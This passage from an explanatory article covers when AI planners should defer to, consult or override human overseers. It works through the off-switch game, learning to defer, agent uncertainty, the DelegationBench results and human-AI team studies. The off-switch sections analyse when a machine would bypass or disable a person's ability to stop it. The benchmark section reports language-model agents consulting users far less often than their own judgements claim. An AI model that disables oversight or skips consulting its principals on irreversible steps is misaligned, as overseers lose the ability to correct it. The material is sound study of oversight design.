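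Human error weakens the result. Suppose the dispatcher gives the wrong answer a fixed share of the time, whatever is at stake. If the planner's range for $k$ is 0 to 600, it should still wait for her if she errs in less than 47% of cases. If it has narrowed the range to between 200 and 350, it should wait only if she errs in less than 12%, because there is less for her to correct.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving kind of error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong. For a machine whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

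$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ measures how sharply that chance rises as the action gets better. A correction is any case in which she overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting for her is worthwhile when the machine is uncertain and her decisions respond to the action's worth, while a confident machine loses more each time she overrules it for no good reason. In the paper's example, a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

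This makes the machine's willingness to be stopped depend on how reliable it estimates the person to be. A planner that wrongly rated the dispatcher as highly unreliable would bypass her. A hard limit on its authority would prevent this. In the paper's calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, so making it doubt everything is not a safe solution. Exaggerating its uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also gives the machine no other way to learn what the person wants. If it had one, it might do better by disabling the switch, finding out what the person wants and then deciding.

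### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. In practice, a dispatcher may not have seen the river gauges, and the planner may lack information from the engineer's latest call. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is rational, that both sides share a payoff and that asking questions doesn't reduce it.

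In one example, an assistant has found some code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code yields 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to agree only when she has the new version, which averages 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code at once, which usually helps and does little damage, and asks only about new code. Part of the gain comes from the user being able to infer, when asked, that the code is new.

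The best policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person in half of cases. If the assistant could also tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one side can decide everything without loss if it knows everything the other side has observed, or if the other side can tell it.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the best policy is to ask every time. When she knows the full number, the assistant does better by running one kind of code immediately, and the average rises from 1 to 1.33. More information provably never lowers the average when both sides follow the best joint policy. But a team that wants the machine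 to consult people more often can't rely on giving those people more information. The machine can also defer less often when it sends a short message that leaves out some of its information.

These policies are best only if both sides understand the game and play it perfectly. An assistant that underestimated the damage old code does would run it without giving the user a chance to object.

### Learning when to hand over

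A planner that hands over has to compare its own judgement with the person's. The simplest method sets a confidence threshold and hands over every case below it. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold when refusing to decide has a fixed cost, but a person's accuracy may vary from case to case. Suppose a planner and an engineer judge bridges from photographs, with equal numbers of each kind:

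| Bridge | Planner correct | Engineer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, by day | 95% | 90% |
| Timber, by day | 80% | 92% |
| Any bridge, by night | 70% | 60% |

The planner is right in 82% of cases when it decides alone. If it hands over every case where its confidence is below 75%, the engineer gets the night photographs, which she judges least accurately, and the team's accuracy falls to 78%. Handing her the timber bridges instead raises the team's accuracy to 86%.

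Methods for learning to defer train a program to make this comparison. If all mistakes are equally bad, it should hand over case $x$ when

$$\Pr(\text{person correct}\mid x)\ >\ \max_y\Pr(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ ranges over the possible answers. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train a single program that has "defer" as an additional answer, in a way that leads to this rule given enough data. The method needs examples of the person's own judgements, and it assumes that she will stay as accurate once the program sends her only selected cases. It also counts correct answers. If a wrongly approved bridge costs a vehicle and a wrongly refused one costs an hour, the program should compare expected losses instead.

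### Before a step that nobody can reverse

Suppose the dispatcher inspects the bridge while the vehicle is on its way, so that the team avoids the pause that would mean treating three fewer patients. If she finds the bridge weak, the vehicle turns round and takes the detour, and the team treats 30 patients instead of 50. If she is always right about the bridge, the team treats an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93 patients, one more than if it asks before departure. Setting off first is better as long as turning round reduces the number treated by less than 30.

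On a track too narrow to turn round on, an answer that arrives during the trip comes too late to help. Setting off first averages 90 and asking before departure averages 92, so the planner should ask first. In terms of Horvitz's thresholds, the planner should leave without asking once $p$ passes 0.85 if the vehicle can turn back, or 0.94 if it can't.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, pointed out in 1974 that when people expect to learn more later, a step that rules out later choices has an additional disadvantage, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk. A planner that scores each action as if no new information could arrive leaves this disadvantage out. A partially observable MDP includes it automatically if asking is an available action at every step, because the planner works backwards from what it could still do after each answer.

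### Many agents and one person

If the dispatcher oversees several vehicles, asking her a question takes time that other crews may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several software agents that send questions to the same person. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period it can search the records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also submit a question. The person is available in each period with probability $a$ and answers at most one question at a time. The agents try to minimise a combined penalty for delay, searches, interruptions and answers.

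Every failed search makes it less likely that the fact is in the records at all. If the initial probability is $p$ and a search finds a recorded fact with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the chance that the next search finds the fact falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. An agent with no other work should search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. In one example, it should ask at once if an interruption is 1.5 times as bad as a period's delay, but only after three failures if an interruption is 8 times as bad. It may also keep searching after it has asked and withdraw the question if it finds the fact first.

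An agent can have more reason to ask when it has other work to do. Wang and colleagues consider a search that settles whether the fact is in the records, with a 50% chance that it is, and a person who is available half the time. Delay, an interruption and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, for an expected penalty of 3.10 compared with 3.30 for asking first. With one unit of other work left, it should ask first, for 3.55 compared with 3.60, because it can work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches. This switch raises its chance of using the person's time from 50% to 75%, so counting questions is a poor way to judge how well an agent uses its overseer.

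Which question a person should answer first can also depend on which others are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but the fact its agent needs is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and the fact its agent needs probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third task. No priority score computed from each task separately can put A and B in the right order in both cases.

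Computing the best joint policy quickly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They solve each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly, then use the extra penalty from sharing the person within each pair as the penalty for using her attention. On 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, this policy's penalty was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and at worst 1.87% above it. On average, the penalty was 18% lower than with always asking and 29% lower than with searching once before asking. Compared with a policy that ignored how questions delay other tasks, it reduced the penalty by only 1.1% with three or four tasks, but by 12.1% in simulations with 48.

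The policies were also run with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. The agents made all 640 choices correctly. When the scripted manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the new policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with the policy that ignored congestion, with a standard deviation of 27.2% across the ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the manager was always available.

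The model assumes that every answer is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. It therefore leaves out the choice the flood case started with, crossing a bridge that is probably sound without asking.

### Can an agent tell how unsure it is?

The rules above depend on a probability, and a wrong one can lead to a worse plan. A program is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a poorly calibrated planner reports that a bridge is 95% likely to be sound, but bridges with that rating hold only 70% of the time. The planner chooses to cross without asking, and 70 patients are treated on average. Asking a perfect dispatcher would have raised the average to 82.

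Language-model agents don't yet report their confidence well enough for it alone to determine when they should act, ask or hand over. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence late in the task, when an agent may have few chances left to correct a mistake.

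Calibrated confidence at each step isn't enough to predict whether an agent will finish a task either, as Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and an agent gets 95% of its steps right and reports 95% confidence in each. If the errors are independent, it completes only 36% of its tasks. If the errors are all concentrated in 5% of the runs, it completes 95%. The confidence at each step is equally accurate in both cases, but it doesn't show which one applies. Lin and colleagues also argue that a useful measure would estimate whether a different action now would change the outcome. There is no reason to interrupt the dispatcher if the run will fail whatever anyone does.

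Other signals do somewhat better than the agent's own statements. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) measures a small language model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to the words of its chosen action. When the uncertainty is too high, a larger and more expensive model makes the decision, so the handover is to another machine rather than a person. On 2,411 steps of simulated household tasks, the small model was more uncertain about a wrong step than a right one in about 70% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The larger model GPT-5.2 judged which steps were wrong. Uncertainty measured from the small model's written reasoning was worse at telling wrong steps from right ones.

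The small model matched the larger one by handing over about 15% of its decisions. In one pairing, the small model completed 68% of the household tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 78%. Handing over uncertain steps raised the small model's result to 81%, while handing over a similar number at random raised it to 77%. The margin of error is a few points, so much of the gain seems to have come from using the better model at all, and less from choosing when to use it. People have too little time to answer random questions, so an agent that defers to them needs a better way of choosing when to ask.

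### Do agents ask when they should?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how ten language models choose between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and one proposed action. They include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, whether it can be undone, how much is at stake, or who will see the result. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a folder. The proposed action is to move a thumbnail to the trash in one version and to delete it permanently in the other.

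Making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which a model chose to act by between 17 and 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the paired scenarios differed in more than the intended feature. Agreement with the three student annotators was a poor guide to this kind of judgement. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for words suggesting risk or missing information. It agreed with the annotators in 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

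In a second test, the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. All ten also stopped to ask less often than they had chosen to ask for permission when judging the same scenarios. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Some of the missing questions may not have been mistakes, because an agent with tools can sometimes choose a safer action that makes asking unnecessary. The two tests also differed in several ways. The second did not show the models a proposed action or mention permission, and Pochampally could not say which difference caused the drop. But a developer who measures caution only by asking a model to judge proposed actions will probably overestimate how often the model consults its user. Switching between equivalent question formats also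 changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 points.

Written rules worked much better. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models tested scored between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were artificial and mostly easy, so they don't show how agents would handle a rule that conflicts with finishing a task. A dispatcher could still use the result by requiring the vehicle to wait for her answer before it enters a track where it can't turn round. The agent would then need to recognise such a track but not estimate its own uncertainty.

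## Does the best plan stay best once people use it?

The dispatcher may reject the plan the planner recommends, or the drivers may follow half of it and then return to their usual route. The clinic benefits only from what the team actually does, so the planner should optimise the team's result, which can call for a different plan from the one that would be best if everyone followed it.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants overrode a forecasting tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. They propose a model in which a person follows the recommended policy with probability $\theta$, the adherence level, and otherwise falls back on her habits:

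$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the habitual one and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is what happens in practice.

Suppose the relief team usually takes the detour, and road crews have just reopened the left branch of a hill track. A vehicle that takes the track and turns left treats 94 patients. Drivers on the track normally turn right, where a landslide now blocks the way, and a vehicle that does so treats only 24. The team follows each piece of advice with probability $\theta$:

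| Share of advice followed | Planner recommends hill track | Planner recommends bridge | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94 | 90 | 59 |
| 80% | 75.8 | 83.8 | 59 |
| 40% | 56.2 | 71.4 | 59 |

The hill track is the best plan, but it works only if the driver follows two pieces of advice in a row. If adherence falls below about 94%, the bridge is the better recommendation. Below 50%, recommending the track is worse than giving no advice.

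Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which recommending the ideal policy does worse than existing practice by an arbitrarily large margin. If existing practice and the adherence level are known, a planner can avoid this by including both in its model and solving an ordinary MDP. Its advice then never does worse than existing practice, because it can always recommend existing practice itself. This guarantee fails if the model or the adherence level is wrong.

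### The most accurate adviser

The same reasoning applies to a machine that gives answers instead of routes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a team in which a person either accepts the machine's answer or works out her own. A correct final answer earns 1, a mistake costs $\beta$, and working it out costs her $\lambda$ in effort. If she is right with probability $a$ when she does the work, and the machine is right with probability $h$, the team's expected utility for a case is

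$$U=\begin{cases}(1+\beta)h-\beta & \text{if she accepts}\\ (1+\beta)a-\beta-\lambda & \text{if she works it out}\end{cases}$$

She should accept when $h$ is at least $a-\lambda/(1+\beta)$. The machine's accuracy appears only in the first line, so it doesn't matter in the cases she will redo.

Suppose an engineer who never makes mistakes judges 100 photographs of bridges with a machine's help. A mistake costs 1 and each check costs her 0.5, so she accepts any answer with a confidence of 75% or more. She can choose between two well-calibrated advisers:

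| | Confident answers | Doubtful answers | Accuracy alone | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 50 at 90% | 50 at 70% | 80% | 65 |
| Adviser 2 | 70 at 90% | 30 at 50% | 78% | 71 |

Adviser 2 is less accurate but more useful to the team. The team makes 7 mistakes with it instead of 5, but the engineer has 20 fewer photographs to check. The result depends on how much effort a check takes. If checking took no effort, she would check everything, and the advisers would be equally useful. If a check took as much effort as a correct answer is worth, she would accept everything, and the more accurate adviser would be more useful.

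Bansal and colleagues trained two types of classifier to maximize expected team utility, using two artificial datasets and four real ones about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. These classifiers had higher expected team utility than ones trained for accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, but were usually less accurate. On the hospital data, training one classifier this way lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points from 88.1% and raised expected team utility from 0.694 to 0.760.

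Those figures are weaker practical evidence than they appear, because expected utility relies on the classifier's own confidence. When Bansal and colleagues instead counted right and wrong answers and the effort of checking, the new classifiers did worse than the accurate ones in all eight comparisons on real data. The results also came from a simulated person who always acted rationally and assumed the machine's confidence was correct. The argument that accuracy is the wrong target still holds, but this training method did not improve results on the real datasets.

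### Do teams beat their better member?

Experiments with real people suggest that a person and a machine together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

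The type of task mattered. When people and machines together chose from a fixed set of options, they did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did 0.19 better. That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 results for creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often contains routine parts that people can leave to a machine, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the machine each made the whole decision.

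Results also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combinations gained 0.46 when people were better and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One research group used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems reviewed, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the machine.

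The better member is a demanding standard because a team can rely on that member only if it knows beforehand which one it is. The experiments identified the better member afterwards by picking the higher of two measured scores, which tends to set the standard slightly too high. The review also leaves out tasks that neither member can do alone. Still, its findings give teams a reason to test a machine's plan and a person's plan separately before assuming that combining them will help.

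People may also need practice with a machine before they can use it well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Studies with feedback tended to show better results, though the evidence was tentative. Explanations were associated with gains over the better member when people also had feedback, and with losses when they did not. Other differences between the studies could explain this pattern, so researchers would need to vary feedback within an experiment to test its effect.

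With newer systems, people and AI together still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, a sample that barely overlaps with their earlier one. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

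Teams did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The earlier review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. The new association is exploratory, and tasks that divide easily may suit teams better anyway. AI agents carried out the search, selection and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the systems in it are probably older than those now in use.

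### Can a method guarantee that teamwork does no harm?

*A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming* (Trautman, 2017) makes it a design requirement that a team never do worse than its better member would alone, even if the machine is unreliable or its model of the person is wrong. The average combination in both reviews does not meet this requirement.

Trautman argues that common ways of sharing control fail it too, because they amount to a weighted average of the two commands:

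$$u_{\text{team}}=K_h u_h+K_R u_R,\qquad K_h+K_R=1$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_R$ is the machine's, and the weights $K_h$ and $K_R$ can change over time. If a driver steers left round a fallen tree and the software steers right, an equal blend of their commands sends the car into the tree. Giving one full control at a time avoids this but discards the other's information.

Trautman's alternative estimates how the person, the machine and everything around them are most likely to move together, using the person's command as evidence, and chooses the machine's next step from that estimate. In one thought experiment, a robot and a person share control of a vehicle near a crowd waiting for a lift. A bell rings. The robot can't interpret it, but the person knows where the crowd will go and steers the other way. The joint estimate can use that knowledge even though the robot doesn't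 understand the bell. Trautman claims to prove that the method meets his requirement "under a variety of circumstances", which is weaker than the unconditional guarantee he asks for.

Any method that relies only on each member's confidence may be unable to offer a general guarantee. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, with several calibrated agents, any rule guaranteed to do no worse than even the least accurate agent must essentially always follow the same agent. The rule may switch to another agent only when that agent is completely certain.

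For example, suppose a planner and an engineer each judge 100 bridges:

| Bridges | Planner's confidence | Planner correct | Engineer's confidence | Engineer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 concrete | 80% | 40 | 70% | 50 |
| 50 timber | 60% | 30 | 70% | 20 |

The planner and the engineer are both calibrated, and each judges 70 bridges correctly. A team that always follows the more confident one uses the planner's answer for concrete bridges and the engineer's for timber, and judges only 60 correctly. With the opposite division, it would judge 80 correctly. The team can't tell from the stated confidences which division is better. It can find out only by comparing the planner's and engineer's answers on past cases, and methods for learning to defer use this kind of information. The result holds for future bridges only if they resemble the past ones.

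### When the best plan looks wrong

People may also reject a good plan because they lack information the planner has. Suppose crews have reopened the left branch of the hill track and the plan uses it, but nobody has told the dispatcher. Her map still shows both branches blocked, so she thinks the recommendation is a mistake and refuses it.

Planning researchers describe this as a difference between the model the machine plans with and the person's picture of that model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) calls a plan inexplicable if it is optimal in the machine's model but not in the person's. An explicable plan is optimal or close to it in the person's model, so it is close to what she expects.

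One remedy is to choose an explicable plan even if it is worse in the machine's model. In the flood, the planner could recommend the bridge, which treats 90 patients instead of 94. Another remedy is model reconciliation, in which the machine tells the person enough about the differences between its model and hers for the plan to make sense to her. If the delay from explaining that the left branch is open reduces the number of patients treated from 94 to 93, the explanation is still worthwhile. If the delay reduces the number below 90, the bridge is the better recommendation.

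Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two remedies. Their planner chooses a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $\mathcal E$ together:

$$\min_{\pi,\mathcal E}\ |\mathcal E|+\alpha\,\bigl[C(\pi)-C^*\bigr]$$

Here $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of facts the machine explains, $C(\pi)$ is the plan's cost in the machine's model, and $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost. The plan must be executable and must be optimal in the person's model after the explanation. The constant $\alpha$ sets how many facts are worth explaining to avoid one unit of extra cost.

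In one example, a robot must photograph a location in a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. Rubble blocks the corridor she expects it to use, but collapsed walls have opened an easier route. With a low $\alpha$, the robot clears rubble from another corridor and explains only that the expected one is blocked. With a higher $\alpha$, it takes the new route and explains two more changes to the map. Even the plan closest to her expectations needs some explanation, because the robot can't carry out the plan she expects.

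Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off with 27 people who played the commander and judged whether plans were optimal. Players gained points for correct judgements and lost a few for each explanation they requested. The three kinds of plan differed sharply in cost:

| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
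| What the person expects | 16 | none |

If these averages described a single mission, the formula would select the lowest-cost plan when $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the expected plan when it is below about 0.13, and the balanced plan in between. Avoiding explanation altogether required a plan with nearly three times the cost of the lowest-cost plan.

People asked for explanations much less often when the plan matched their map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which penalised mistakes heavily, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route even on one's own map. They therefore suggest that the formula should also count the effort of understanding a plan. The study was small, and it measured requests for explanation, not how often a commander would refuse a plan in a real emergency.

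*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people, also describes planners that don't have to make a plan fully explicable. They weigh any remaining strangeness against the resources needed to carry out the plan and explain it. This suits a commander who would accept a slightly odd route but has no time to hear why it is best.

### Responsible for a plan she can't check

A plan that looks right can also be dangerous if it leads to over-reliance, which means following a machine's advice without enough checking, including when the advice is wrong. Bansal and colleagues assume that a person accepts every confident answer, but they warn that this behaviour can be dangerous in real use because a machine with a good record may still fail when conditions change. Explicable plans could add to this danger, because if the dispatcher's map is out of date, a plan chosen to match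 it may get less scrutiny than a strange-looking one.

Organisations often keep a person in charge for reasons other than accuracy. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if a machine is more accurate than the people using it, they can improve their results just by always following it, which raises the question of why they should be involved without an ethical or legal reason. Responsibility is one such reason. According to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, an AI system "cannot bear responsibility", so people have to provide accountability and critical scrutiny.

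A person who is accountable for a plan will check it carefully only if she has time. Suppose the dispatcher needs 20 minutes to compare the planner's bridge estimate with the river gauges, but the vehicle has to leave in five. If she approves the crossing unchecked, she becomes answerable for it, but the vehicle still has a 10% chance of being lost, and the pause for her approval lowers the average number of patients treated from 90 to 87. If she refuses whatever she can't check, the average falls to 56.

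One response is to give the person using the plan something she can check more quickly. In *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016) describe RADAR, a system that leaves the planning to people and warns them about problems. They chose this design because a planner's model is rarely complete and because the person may have to answer for the result.

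RADAR uses landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. In a fire-fighting example, every plan for a small fire needs either large or small fire engines. If a station has too few, RADAR alerts the commander, who can request more before she settles the rest of her plan. She can probably confirm that an engine is missing much faster than she can check a complete schedule.

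All seven people in a preliminary survey found RADAR's alerts relevant. Four thought an alert should block the plan, while the others wanted a warning they could ignore. Seven people's opinions don't show whether RADAR prevents mistakes. Commanders could also rely on the alerts too much, since one who sees no alert may conclude that her plan is sound when the problem is missing from the model.

### Fitting plans to habits

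Adjusting plans to what people expect and will follow could lock in their mistakes. If the planner always recommends the bridge because drivers turn the wrong way on the hill track, they may never learn that the left branch is open. The planner's records will then contain no evidence that drivers could use the track, and their old habit will keep looking unchangeable.

People can also keep rejecting good advice indefinitely. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recount, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan studied decision-makers who see the true result only when they act. For example, a doctor who overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy may never find out whether the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan showed that even a rational person can fail to learn how accurate the machine is and can keep overruling it some of the time.

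One reply is that people's habits often reflect information the planner lacks. Software at the Chinese retailer Alibaba recommended boxes for packing orders but didn't account for goods that fold or compress, so warehouse workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes. When researchers changed the recommendations that workers were likely to overrule, deviations fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. At the car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides lowered profitability overall and for products with declining sales, but raised it for products with growing sales.

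That reply covers only the habits that contain useful information. Some of Alibaba's workers chose larger boxes than recommended, perhaps because these were easier to pack, and this wasted time and money. To tell useful deviations from wasteful ones, an organisation has to record what people did and how it turned out.

When a habit is simply a mistake, the planner can still adapt to it while the team works to change it. Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot that has learned new manoeuvres and introduces them a few at a time, so that its user has time to learn what it can now do. Feedback after each mission could help in the same way, if the tentative pattern in the reanalysed studies holds up.

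The adherence calculation also shows how many more patients the team could treat if drivers changed their habit. With drivers who follow 80% of the advice, the best recommendation is the bridge, and the team treats 83.8 patients on average. If drivers followed all of the advice, recommending the hill track would let the team treat 94. The relief organisation can compare that gain of about 10 patients per flood with the cost of training its drivers to take the left branch. After the training, it would have to measure adherence again, because a planner that still assumed 80% would keep recommending the bridge.

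## How is plan quality measured in practice?

A single outcome doesn't show whether a plan was good. A plan with a 10% chance of failing will fail one time in ten, even if everyone judged it correctly. If the relief team crosses the bridge and the river sweeps the vehicle away, the clinic gets nothing and the district may ask who chose such a bad plan. A careless driver who crossed without looking at the river could still get through if the bridge held that day.

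Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to people, including the odds the decision-maker had known. People rated the same decision lower when it had ended badly.

A single result still gives some evidence about the estimate behind the plan. Suppose the team began with equal trust in the planner's estimate of a 0.9 chance of a safe crossing and an engineer's estimate of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the planner's figure should fall from 50% to 17% after a collapse, but rise only to 64% after a safe crossing. A team that started out 95% confident in the planner's figure should still be 79% confident after a collapse.

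When failures are rare, results come in too slowly to judge a planner. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate for jet transport of about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a new system does no worse would take about 300 million flight hours without a collision. Developers therefore ask experts to judge plans or run the plans in simulation.

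### Plans that officers would accept

The US Air Force has published the share of machine-made plans that were fit to use. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend two weeks building tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) describes the first round, held in Las Vegas in April 2025. In the July round, the tools matched weapons to targets. In the September round, they produced courses of action, or outline plans for a whole problem, such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled navy ship.

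Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for the September round, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, the software generated plans in under a minute and was "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for plans made by people, who typically took about 19 minutes. Cutting 19 minutes to under one would save about 95% of the time, so the 90% figure must come from a different comparison, which the Air Force did not explain.

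The published account also does not define "viable and tactically valid". The phrase probably means that a crew could carry out the plan with the aircraft, fuel and time it has, and that an experienced officer would find the tactics sound. The account also omits who judged the plans, how many they scored, and whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the top score tends to overstate a tool's true rate, because the highest scorer has usually had some luck as well as being good. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80%, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best would score about 89% on average. Such luck could hardly produce a 49-point lead unless the judges scored very few plans, but it is a reason to test the best tool again on new problems and to publish the other tools' scores.

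Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further cautions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress, giving them about 20 pages of documents to absorb and an hour for problems beyond their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% score had reworked every spreadsheet and narrative document into a form its software could use, so the score partly measures its staff's preparation. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

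An older test of an army planning aid called CADET shows how to collect expert judgements more fairly. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes the test, which used five scenarios from US Army exercises and nine serving officers as judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels.

The experimenters gave plans from the machine, CADET, the same visual style as the staff's and assigned the plans to judges at random. The grades hardly differed, although CADET's plans took about 20 minutes to produce and the staff's took about 16 person-hours. Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the judges could have agreed on a plan that would fail.

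### What a pass mark leaves out

A viability score is the share of plans that meet a pass mark, which is much like the aspiration level in satisficing, so it can't rank the plans that pass. Suppose one planner offers the relief team ten versions of the detour, all of which work. Another offers the bridge and a helicopter that can't fly in the wind. The first planner scores 100% for viability and the second 50%, but only the second has found a plan that treats 90 patients on average instead of 59. The score also leaves out how likely a plan is to succeed and what the team would lose if it failed.

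The number of plans a system produces is also a poor measure of their quality. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in the July 2025 round, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions are invalid, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes to review them.

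The department said the software was about as accurate as people. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the programme's team, was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but he said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Both descriptions can be true if the staff made mistakes about as often as the software.

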